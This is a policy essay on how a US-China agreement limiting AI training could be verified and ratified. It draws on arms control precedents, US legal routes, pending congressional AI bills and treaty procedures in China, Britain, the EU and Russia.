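Dodge and Hochberg's argument is stronger on what happens after a violation. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Versailles treaty and did nothing effective about it. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* makes a similar judgement about later treaties, calling the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes". An agreement that let the injured side suspend its own limits soon after a documented breach would partly address this worry.

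Some sceptics would accept verification if it were strict enough. A former staff member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), argued that a nuclear treaty with China would need stricter verification than New START, especially if it covered small, mobile weapons that are easy to hide. A few thousand chips are also easy to hide, so senators who accept that argument would presumably apply it to an AI agreement.

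### Why stricter inspection can lose votes

If the United States demanded to inspect Chinese data centres, it would almost certainly have to let Chinese inspectors into its own. Stricter checks can therefore lose votes as well as win them, because many senators will worry about both Chinese cheating and the exposure of American secrets.

In 1990 the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted to measure Soviet nuclear explosions, but it also found that Soviet visitors might spy on American weapons programmes. The new protocol let the United States escort the visitors, control their travel and search their baggage. It also required devices that limited what the monitoring equipment could pick up. The committee still complained that nobody had fully assessed the risks or settled who would pay for the protection.

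It therefore recommended a condition that would have stopped the president from completing ratification until he certified that the protections were ready. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, promised in a letter that the administration would take no action that compromised vulnerable programmes. Boren said that this satisfied him personally and that he no longer saw a need for the condition. He also feared that a delay might make the United States miss a chance to monitor a Soviet test. Soviet teams went on to monitor two American tests under the treaty, but the United States never monitored a Soviet one because Gorbachev stopped testing in 1991.

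AI companies have more to lose from a careless inspection than nuclear test sites did. Inspectors at a test site could measure the size of an explosion from a crushed cable without learning the bomb's design. An AI model is a file, so an inspector who copied it would have the finished product. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposed agreement.

Instruments that reveal only one fact can reduce this conflict. The neutron detector let inspectors identify which missile they were looking at and learn little else. An AI equivalent might show only whether a cluster was training a model, without revealing the code or data. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run on a separate cluster that both governments trusted, so that the company's files didn't have to be sent to the other country.

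The test ban treaty also reserved the closest inspection for the cases that mattered most. Its limit was 150 kilotons, but the right to inspect began at 35. The committee admitted that yields this low would be harder to monitor than the limit itself. The lower threshold was still useful, because a government hiding a very large test had to make it look smaller than 35 kilotons, not just 150. An AI agreement could similarly leave small clusters alone, require reports from medium ones and send inspectors only to the largest, so most companies would never have a foreign inspector visit.

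A sceptical legislature will be less likely to accept remote control of chips than inspection. Some engineers propose chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. This would enforce a limit with few inspections, but Ansari expects governments to reject a system that lets someone else switch off their computers. The proposed remedy is to require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has designed that in detail.

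### Testing the tools before the talks end

The 1988 tests took place almost two years before the two presidents signed the protocol, so senators could judge results rather than promises when they voted. An AI agreement needs similar tests before ratification, because the most revealing checks have never been tried against someone determined to cheat.

The two governments could begin with a joint trial that exposes no real secrets. Each would set up a small cluster and run both training and ordinary work on it, with some of the training disguised. The other side would then use its instruments to try to tell them apart. The trial would show how often the instruments missed a violation or raised a false alarm, which are the figures needed for an intelligence estimate. A bad result would be embarrassing, but less damaging during the talks than during a Senate hearing.

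American officials can also practise verification without China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes developing the tools to enforce existing export controls, which would be useful even if no treaty followed. It describes video tours of data centres, in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established. But buyers who want American chips have a reason to cooperate, so success with them wouldn't prove that the methods work against a hostile government.

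Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters inside chips could take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. Meanwhile, chipmaking may become less concentrated, which would make registers harder to keep. These are reasons to start soon with simple equipment. A first agreement could rely on registers, satellites and inspections, with a limit high enough for those methods to detect violations, and add better instruments once they are shown to work.

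The governments should also exchange basic data when they sign, or earlier. The negotiators of 1974 postponed their exchange until ratification, and the treaty faced years of accusations that the data might have settled. For AI, the equivalent would be a list of large data centres, with the number of chips and normal power use of each. American agencies could check the Chinese list against their own satellite images before the hearings, so senators would know before they voted whether China's first declaration was honest.

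## Treaty, statute or executive agreement: which legal route is best?

Senators can check China's first declaration before voting only if the president submits the agreement to them, and he may prefer not to. He has four legal routes. An Article II treaty goes to the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement rests on ordinary legislation passed by both houses. A president can make a sole executive agreement without Congress, and it still binds the country under international law. A political commitment has no legal force.

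| Route | Approval at home | Likely speed | Power over private companies | How a later president gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | Months to decades | Usually needs a separate law | Gives notice, probably without asking Congress |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Months to years | Full, if the same law provides it | May be able to leave alone, but the domestic law stays until Congress repeals it |
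| Sole executive agreement | The president | Days or weeks | Very little beyond existing law | Gives notice |
| Political commitment | The president | Immediate | None beyond existing law | Stops observing it |

For a limit on AI training, the best route is probably a single statute that approves the agreement and gives an American agency the power to enforce it. An incident channel can begin as just a political commitment, as long as Congress separately requires companies to report incidents.

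### What a president can do alone

The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 without the Senate's approval. A 1996 Department of Justice legal opinion for the National Security Council, *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations*, cites the hotline alongside two unwritten understandings with the Soviet Union. One halted nuclear tests from 1958 until the Soviets resumed testing in 1961. The other kept nuclear weapons out of orbit from 1963 until the Outer Space Treaty made the ban binding in 1967.

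None of these arrangements restricted private companies. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who ordered companies to stop training models to keep a promise to China could expect a similar lawsuit, so he would look for an existing law to rely on. Joe Biden did this in October 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a much milder requirement than a limit on training. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

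Sole executive agreements are binding, but the courts have said little about the limits of a president's power to make them. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists several recent ones, including a security agreement with Ukraine. Agreements that Congress never voted on are also easy to leave. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without a vote in Congress, then Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

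### What the president has to tell Congress

Since 1972 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of international agreements that don't go to the Senate as treaties. In 2022 Congress extended the act to important political commitments. The Congressional Research Service explains that the secretary must now send the texts every month to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees, and state the legal authority for each. The State Department must also publish many of the texts.

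A political commitment counts if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee writes to the secretary about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee used this power to request the administration's arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States, and the secretary later supplied the text. A committee leader could request the terms of the US-China incident channel in the same way.

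These rules may not cover agreements on military AI. The law exempts political commitments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It also requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but has no similar rule for oral political commitments. Treasury Secretary Bessent described an understanding on military AI after the Shenzhen meeting, but no text has been published. Because of these gaps in the law, the understanding might never reach Congress.

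Reporting an agreement to Congress doesn't give Congress a vote on it. Under the State Department's regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, an agreement remains valid even if officials break the reporting rules. Congress has sometimes penalized late reporting by barring spending on the agreements involved. It did so in 1988 and 1989, and again from 2005 to 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*.

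### Agreements that go ahead unless Congress objects

Congress can also demand a chance to reject a president's agreement, as it did with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a political commitment in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and the United States relaxed sanctions. Obama could relax them without new legislation because Congress had already written waivers into the sanctions laws. An AI agreement would have to impose restrictions rather than lift them, so it couldn't rely on waivers.

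The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate passed by 98 votes to 1 in May 2015, gave Congress time to review the nuclear deal with Iran before Obama could waive sanctions. In September, 58 senators voted to bring a resolution of disapproval to a final vote, two short of the 60 they needed. The deal went ahead with the support of 42 senators, far fewer than a treaty requires. Before the deal was final, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it, and Trump abandoned it in 2018.

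The review law still applies to agreements about Iran's nuclear programme, whether or not they are binding. The president has five days to submit an agreement, and Congress then normally has 30 days to review it, according to the AhlulBayt News Agency's *Is Trump Required to Submit the Iran-U.S. Memorandum of Understanding to Congress*. Trump signed a memorandum with Iran on 17 June 2026, and the White House gave Congress a copy the next day, as The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026) reported. Sending the copy does not by itself mean that the White House accepts that the review law applies.

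Senators disagreed about whether the law applied to the memorandum. In Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress — for now* (2026), the Republican Josh Hawley called the memorandum "a template for further negotiations" and doubted that Congress had a role. Tim Kaine, a Democrat who helped draft the law, said that depended on whether the text dealt with the nuclear programme. AhlulBayt, an Iranian outlet, reports that the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith thought the law applied but that Congress and the courts probably couldn't make Trump follow it. By 19 September an Iranian spokesman was talking about reviving the memorandum, according to Dunya News' *Iran says efforts underway for revival of Islamabad memorandum with US* (2026).

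Civil nuclear agreements follow a similar procedure, except that they are binding. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets the terms on which the United States may share nuclear technology, and an agreement that meets them can take effect after 90 days unless Congress passes a resolution against it. Gulf News' *Resolution aims to block US-Saudi nuclear pact lacking safeguards* describes the latest case, in which Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution against Trump's agreement with Saudi Arabia. They object that the agreement doesn't stop Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or require the strongest international inspections. The resolution could come to a vote after 29 November 2026. Even if both houses passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house.

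The two-thirds rule therefore favours the president under these laws. If all 100 senators vote, the 34 votes that could defeat a treaty are enough to save an agreement that Congress can stop only by overriding a veto.

Congress could write a similar law for AI agreements. It might authorise any agreement that keeps training limits within a stated range, applies equally to China and allows inspections, then give itself 90 days to object. That would suit an agreement whose limits need frequent changes. But Congress would have to pass the law first, and senators who distrust the president would see that they had kept little power. They could ask for a vote of approval instead, or for conditions. When Congress approved a nuclear agreement with China in 1985, it required the president to certify several things about Chinese behaviour before exports could begin, and no president did so until 1998.

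### The arms agreement that Congress approved by statute

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date and went to the Senate as an Article II treaty. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and Nixon asked both houses to approve it by joint resolution, a form of ordinary legislation. He signed the resolution on 30 September, and the agreement entered into force three days later.

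The statute took longer than the treaty, which the Senate had approved on 3 August, and Nixon still had to accept conditions. Congress included in the joint resolution Henry Jackson's demand that a later treaty give the two sides equal numbers.

Both measures passed by huge margins, so the case doesn't show that a statute can save an arms agreement that lacks the support of two thirds of the Senate. Presidents have also rarely sought approval for arms agreements by statute since then. The Department of Justice quotes a State Department lawyer who wrote in 1988 that, with one exception, every significant arms control agreement of recent decades had gone to the Senate as a treaty.

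### Does the armaments statute cover AI?

A 1961 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, prevents a president from making some agreements alone. It bars any action under an act of Congress that would oblige the country to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes further legislation. In 1994 Congress narrowed the rule to cover only reductions or limits made "in a militarily significant manner".

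Whether it applies to AI depends on what "armaments" means. A model that writes software or answers medical questions isn't an armament in the ordinary sense. Another section of the same chapter lists armaments separately from "technology with potential military application", which suggests that Congress didn't regard every militarily useful technology as an armament. A lawyer could reply that the Pentagon buys its AI from private companies, so limiting those companies also limits the armed forces. That argument would stretch the text, but it would grow stronger if the military came to depend on the largest models.

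| AI agreement | Would the statute apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel or shared testing methods | No | It limits no forces or weapons |
| Training limit for private companies only | Probably not | It limits the armed forces only indirectly |
| Human control over military decisions | Perhaps, if binding | It could limit how the armed forces use some weapons |
| Training limit that covers the military | Probably | It limits what the armed forces can build |
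| Ban on superintelligence that covers the military | Probably | It rules out a possible weapon, even one that nobody has built |

MIRI's draft treaty and the one by Scher and colleagues both cover the armed forces, so their supporters should assume that the statute applies and that a sole executive agreement won't be enough. A political commitment is harder to classify because it doesn't legally bind the country. Ronald Reagan argued in 1980 that observing SALT II before ratification would violate the statute, but as president he observed the treaty's limits himself. A president might also claim that the statute restricts only actions he takes under acts of Congress, not those he takes under his constitutional powers.

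The statute accepts either a treaty or legislation, so it doesn't prevent Congress from approving an AI agreement by majority vote.

### Can a statute replace a treaty?

The Constitution sets a two-thirds rule for treaties but has no clause on congressional-executive agreements. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, argued in 1995 that the treaty clause must therefore be the only legal route. The two-thirds rule protects a minority of states from commitments that a bare majority favours, and it would offer little protection if a president could avoid it whenever he lacked the votes.

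The Department of Justice rejected this view in its 1996 opinion, concluding that Congress could let the president change the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without the Senate's consent. It argued that Congress can add its own powers over war and defence to the president's authority over foreign affairs. The practice is also old. Congress authorised foreign loans in 1790 and postal agreements in 1792, and it later annexed Texas and Hawaii by joint resolution.

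The choice of legal route can decide whether an agreement passes. The Senate rejected a treaty to annex Texas in 1844, with 16 votes in favour and 35 against. Congress annexed Texas the next year by a joint resolution, which passed the Senate by 27 votes to 25. Congress also approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) by statute in 1993, with 61 senators in favour and 38 against. The same vote would have been five short of the two-thirds majority needed for a treaty.

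Courts have mostly avoided deciding whether an agreement should have been a treaty. When opponents claimed that NAFTA should have been one, a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the question was political and that judges shouldn't decide it. An AI company would have a stronger reason to sue, because the government would be stopping its work. But Congress can regulate large AI companies under its power over interstate commerce, so a training limit in the statute would probably survive even if a court decided that the agreement should have been a treaty.

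The Senate may be a bigger obstacle than the courts. When it approved New START in 2010, it declared that further agreements to limit American forces in a militarily significant way could be made only as treaties. That declaration doesn't override the 1961 statute, but it shows what senators expect. Some senators who liked an AI agreement might still vote against a bill that seemed to take away the Senate's special role. A president should ask the Foreign Relations Committee's leaders about this before choosing a route.

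Passing the agreement as a statute normally takes 60 senators to end debate, only seven fewer than a treaty needs when all 100 vote, and the bill must also pass the House. Congress could reduce the 60 to 51 by agreeing in advance to hold a final vote without a filibuster or amendments, as it has often done for trade agreements. The ban on amendments would also reassure the other government that Congress wouldn't rewrite the deal.

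### Are statutory agreements more dependable?

Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that the United States should use statutes for most of its international agreements, partly because they are more democratic. Both houses vote, and a small minority of senators can't block a measure that most of the country's representatives support. She also thinks statutes make American promises more dependable. Congress can approve an agreement and pass the law to carry it out at the same time, whereas a treaty often needs a second vote to implement it, which may come late or never. She also argues that a president acting alone can withdraw from a treaty more easily than he can undo a commitment Congress has made by statute.

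Her point about implementation fits the chemical weapons treaty well, since Congress didn't pass the implementing law until about 18 months after ratification.

Her claim about withdrawal is more doubtful. Curtis Bradley, another law professor, argued in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* (2018) that presidents can leave these agreements on much the same terms as treaties. But presidents can't repeal the domestic law, so one who left an AI agreement would still have to enforce the American training limit until Congress repealed it, unless the law made the limit depend on membership.

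Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) compared how long American agreements had stayed in force and found that treaties tended to outlast executive agreements, including those that rested on statutes. One explanation is that a president who spends months winning the votes of two thirds of the Senate shows other governments that he is serious. But presidents may also choose the treaty route for the agreements they most expect to keep, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the route itself.

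Congress can make either kind of agreement harder to leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* describes a provision in the defence authorisation act for 2024 meant to stop a president from withdrawing from NATO unilaterally. The Department of Justice had claimed in 2020 that only the president may decide to withdraw from a treaty and that Congress can't interfere. No court has settled who is right, so a foreign government shouldn't rely too heavily on such a provision.

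For AI, domestic law probably matters more than the agreement's legal form. A government wondering whether American companies will keep to a limit would first check whether an agency can punish them for breaking it.

### Passing the domestic law first

The United States passed a domestic law before the Senate received the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol that cuts the use of hydrofluorocarbons. These gases cool refrigerators and air conditioners but also warm the climate. In December 2020 Trump signed a large spending bill in which Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency to reduce their production and use by 85 per cent over 15 years. Biden sent the amendment to the Senate in November 2021.

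The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than it needed, with 21 Republicans in favour. American companies already had to make the required cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), so rejecting the amendment would have spared them little. Joining also benefited them because the amendment restricts HFC trade with countries that stay out. Before the final vote, senators added a condition that the administration propose ending China's treatment as a developing country, a status that gives China more time to make its own cuts.

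This order avoids the delay and the bargaining over exemptions that followed the Senate's vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also gives senators some experience with the rules before they commit the country to them.

An AI treaty would have less industry support than this comparison suggests. Large American chemical companies had already developed replacements for the old gases and expected to sell them abroad, so industry groups lobbied for ratification. AI companies have no substitute for large training runs. Few would welcome a limit on them, though some might prefer a worldwide limit to one that binds only their own companies.

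A domestic limit could also weaken the American position in the talks, because Beijing would have less reason to make concessions in return for restrictions that Washington had already adopted. Congress could address this by making the limit take effect only when China accepts an equivalent one. The Supreme Court upheld a similar conditional law in *Field v. Clark* (1892), which the Department of Justice cites in its defence of statutory agreements. That law let the president restore import duties on goods from countries whose own duties he found unfair. A law limiting AI training should name the limit and the agency that enforces it, since the Court now expects Congress to speak clearly when it delegates major economic powers.

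Congress could put some powers into effect immediately because they are useful whatever China does. For example, incident reports and a register of large data centres would help American officials without requiring companies to give up any AI training.

### Which pending AI bills would help?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most developed of the bills that could do this. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning together. This would close the gap in the MIRI drafts that lets a company post-train one model repeatedly.

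Under the bill, companies would have to report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit, and the largest would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety measures. These duties would create the domestic reporting system that an incident channel needs. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office mentions only American officials as recipients of the reports, so Congress should add a clause letting the department share them with another government.

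The bill would not support a standing limit on training. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and exceeding an agreed limit would not by itself meet that test. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, whereas limits in the published treaty drafts are expected to fall as algorithms improve. The bill would not cover runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, which Scher and colleagues would ban.

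The new office might also struggle to take on foreign inspections because its other duties would already stretch it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists those duties, which include writing several sets of rules, licensing assessors and reviewing every incident report.

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. (Senator Mark Warner uses the same name for a different proposal on testing AI models.) *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Jacobs's office, describes how their bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. The bill would let states pass stricter rules, while the FRONTIER Act would block many of them. The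 sponsors are still taking advice on the text, so this is a good time to ask for clauses that an international agreement would need.

The third proposal would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, according to the bill's summary. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development, and the government would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

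| Power an agreement might need | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act outline | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Federal monitoring of frontier systems |
| Emergency orders to stop a model | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Yes | A general pause, then federal rules |
| A standing limit on training | No | None announced | A pause and a ban, with no compute threshold in the summary |
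| Access for foreign inspectors | No | None announced | Not in the summary |
| Approval of an international agreement | No | None announced | Tells the government to seek one |

The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to the powers that a pause or a ban would need, but its definition of superintelligence could arguably cover products already on sale. The summary includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes different criteria, such as the ability to speed up AI research or resist being shut down. An agreement and its implementing law should use the same definition, or companies could comply with one and break the other. The American pause would also begin without any promise from China, so the bill would need a condition like the one in the 1892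 case to preserve bargaining power.

None of the three bills would be enough for the published treaty drafts, which also require chip registers, inspections and a compute limit that can be lowered. The FRONTIER Act would provide most of the powers needed for an incident channel and some of those needed for shared testing rules. It was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, and sponsors could then add the missing powers.

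### Why Congress can't make an agreement by itself

Congress can override the president's veto of a law with two thirds of each house, but only the president can negotiate with China or commit the United States to an international agreement, even when a statute authorises it. He can also refuse to complete an agreement that Congress has approved, just as he can decline to ratify a treaty.

In 1986 Congress imposed sanctions on apartheid South Africa over President Reagan's veto, and American companies had to obey them. The law also called for talks with other industrial democracies on joint sanctions, but Reagan still controlled American diplomacy. In February 1987 his administration vetoed a proposal at the United Nations for mandatory sanctions modelled on the American ones.

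The Sanders and Casar bill's instruction to seek agreements would have the same weakness. A president who opposed it could send a junior official to the talks, make demands that China was sure to reject, or claim that Congress had no right to direct negotiations. Lawmakers could pressure him by holding up nominations or money he wanted, but they couldn't make him reach a deal.

A conditional training limit wouldn't let Congress bypass a reluctant president either, because Congress would normally leave it to the president to decide whether China has accepted an equivalent limit.

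## How would other governments approve the same agreement?

If Congress passed a training limit that took effect only when China accepted an equivalent one, the start date for American companies would depend on Beijing's approval procedure as well as Washington's. To join the agreement, Britain or the European Union would have to approve it through their own procedures too. The power to block a treaty often lies with a different body from the one that formally approves it.

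| Government | Formal approval | Who can really stop it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A vote of the legislature's Standing Committee | The Communist Party's leaders | Local officials and companies may not comply |
| United Kingdom | 21 sitting days before Parliament without an objection | The Commons, mainly by refusing to pass a law the treaty needs | The government may sign and never introduce the law |
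| European Union | A Council decision, with the European Parliament's consent | A large enough minority of governments, or a majority of the Parliament | The EU can't commit its members' armed forces |

### China: quick approval, uncertain compliance

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties. The committee has about 175 members and usually meets every two months, while the full Congress meets once a year. A 1990 law lists the agreements that must go to the committee, including those that conflict with Chinese law and those whose parties have agreed to require ratification. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many of the others. Drafters who want the Standing Committee to vote can therefore include a ratification clause.

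The Standing Committee is not known to have rejected a treaty that the party's leaders supported. In practice, Xi and the small group at the top of the party decide whether and when to ratify. The committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but China did not deposit its ratification until 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. In 2016 the committee approved the Paris Agreement on the day that Xi and Obama handed over their ratifications together. China signed the CTBT in 1996, and for two decades its officials have said that the legislature is still reviewing it. That delay is more likely due to the leaders' reluctance to commit before the United States does than to doubts among the legislators.

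Approval could be fast if Xi wanted an agreement, but a vote in Beijing is weak evidence that China will carry it out. *A Narrow Path*, one of the proposals with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can shut down projects or dissolve companies. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party. In 2020 they halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. Regulators that act so quickly on the leaders' wishes could also overlook a training run the leaders favoured.

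Local governments in China could weaken a limit even if Beijing meant to keep it. They enforce many national rules, but their officials are promoted partly for delivering growth and investment. During the campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, and they stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Anhui province backs the AI company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built a cluster of cloud computing centres. Officials there would have similar reasons to delay an inspection or alter a report.

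Companies might get around the rules, for example by training several models below the threshold and combining them into a stronger one. Companies everywhere would be tempted to do this, but in China penalties are less predictable and internal review boards rarely have the standing to object.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. International inspectors visit Chinese civilian nuclear sites alongside Chinese agencies that belong to party-led ministries, and the arrangement has worked reasonably well. An AI agreement could likewise require competent staff, shared records and outside checks instead of a regulator that Beijing doesn't control. It could also make the central government responsible for every inspection. Joint training and equipment for local staff would let outsiders see more of what happens in the provinces without accusing anyone of cheating.

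These measures wouldn't help if the leaders themselves decided to break the agreement. China still has trouble making the most advanced chips in large numbers, so the prospect of buying them abroad is a reason to comply. That reason will weaken as Chinese chipmakers improve. A sceptical senator could therefore argue for a fixed term, because China's incentives to join may not last as long as the agreement.

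### The United Kingdom: two votes that a government usually wins

British governments negotiate and ratify treaties on their own authority, but the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires them to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. Parliament can't amend the text, and the government can ratify if neither house objects in that time.

If the House of Lords objects to a treaty, the minister only has to explain why ratification should go ahead. In January 2024 the Lords voted that the government shouldn't ratify an asylum treaty with Rwanda until its safeguards were in place, and the government ratified it three months later. If the House of Commons objects, the minister must also wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can object again, with no limit on the number of times. But the government controls most of the Commons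 timetable and has no duty to schedule a debate. A minister can also bypass the procedure in what the act calls exceptional cases.

Parliament has a stronger veto over domestic law than over treaties. A treaty doesn't change British law until Parliament legislates, so a government that needed new powers over AI companies would have to pass a bill, which members can amend. British governments usually get the necessary law passed before they ratify. In March 1998, for example, Parliament approved an act banning nuclear explosions and allowing inspections, and Britain ratified the CTBT the following month.

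The first AI treaty has gone less smoothly. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *UK signs first treaty on AI and human rights* that the convention's principles would have to be put into domestic law and that the government was expected to publish an AI bill that year. Two years later, the government's update on its AI plans listed no bill on frontier systems, and Britain still hadn't ratified the convention.

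### The European Union: who has the power to agree?

In the European Union, the Commission usually negotiates an agreement. The Council, which represents the 27 member governments, decides whether to sign it and then whether to "conclude" it, the EU's term for ratifying. For most subjects the Council needs the support of 15 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, so four governments representing more than 35 per cent can block an agreement.

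The European Parliament must consent to agreements in fields where it normally helps make the law. It votes yes or no by simple majority. In 2012 it rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement by 478 votes to 39, although the EU had already signed it.

The EU can act alone when an agreement would affect existing EU rules. According to EU Monitor, a site that follows EU legislation, the EU used this ground to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention. If an agreement also covers powers that the member states have kept, each of them has to ratify it as well, often through its own parliament. The EU signed a trade agreement with Canada in 2016, after the Belgian region of Wallonia had held it up, and nine years later about ten member states had still not ratified it.

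EU members have kept control over national security, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, excludes military uses. The EU could probably join on its own if the agreement limited only private companies' AI training. If the limit also covered the armed forces, as in both MIRI drafts, all 27 member states would almost certainly have to approve it.

Members of the European Parliament seem open to a treaty. They voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. But the resolution was mainly about AI in the EU's own institutions and doesn't commit anyone to a particular text.

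### START II and the two legislatures that blocked each other

*The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) observed that treaties usually pass easily in authoritarian states, where the executive holds all the power, and in parliamentary democracies, where it controls the legislature. Russia in the 1990s fitted neither description. A treaty needed a majority in the Duma, the lower house, where President Boris Yeltsin's opponents were strong, and then in the upper house.

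George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. The treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range nuclear warheads and scrapped land-based missiles that carried more than one warhead. The US Senate approved it easily in January 1996. Yeltsin had sent it to the Duma the previous June, but many members objected to NATO's plans to expand, to American missile defences and to the cost. Russia would have had to build new single-warhead missiles to keep up with the United States.

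Clinton and Yeltsin tried to meet these objections in 1997. They agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 warheads in a later treaty, so that Russia would need fewer new missiles, though Russian experts thought the figure would have to be nearer 1,000 to 1,500. They extended START II's deadline for the cuts to the end of 2007. They also settled which missile defences the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed, because most Duma members wanted that treaty to survive.

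Conservatives in the Senate wanted to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and Clinton had given them a way to do it. Bunn and Rhinelander report that one of his concessions to get a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention was a promise to submit the agreements on missile defence to the Senate. In return for approving a change to a treaty on conventional forces, the Senate had also made him promise to submit an agreement that recognised Russia and other former Soviet republics as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. If senators rejected that agreement, opponents could argue that the treaty no longer had a second party. These concessions had helped other treaties through the Senate but made START II harder to complete.

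The Duma put off its vote after American and British air strikes on Iraq in December 1998, and again when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia the following March. In April 2000, after elections produced a Duma friendlier to the new president, Vladimir Putin, it approved START II by 288 votes to 131. But under the law approving it, the treaty could not take effect until the United States ratified the 1997 agreements. Clinton never submitted them, since they had little chance of passing. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

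The US Senate and the Russian Duma both voted for START II, but the Duma added a condition that put its version outside the Senate's "win-set", Putnam's term for the set of agreements that could win ratification.

Bunn and Rhinelander suggested that governments waiting for a treaty to be ratified take matching steps that need no legislative approval, though they saw such steps as temporary. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from Europe and from surface ships, and dismantle more than 3,000 warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar withdrawals and took about 500 long-range missiles off alert. The United States and China could announce parallel measures on AI while a treaty was awaiting ratification, although neither could easily check what the other had done.

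### How Russia took back a ratification

The Duma approved the CTBT a week after START II, and Russia ratified it in June 2000. In October 2023 Putin suggested that Russia could "mirror" the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The Duma voted unanimously over two days to withdraw the ratification, the upper house followed a week later, and Putin signed the law on 2 November. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and promised not to test unless the United States did.

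Russia's Duma delayed START II for almost five years. It later lost almost all its independence, although the rules for approving treaties hardly changed. A negotiator should therefore ask who controls a legislature now, as well as what the constitution allows it to do.

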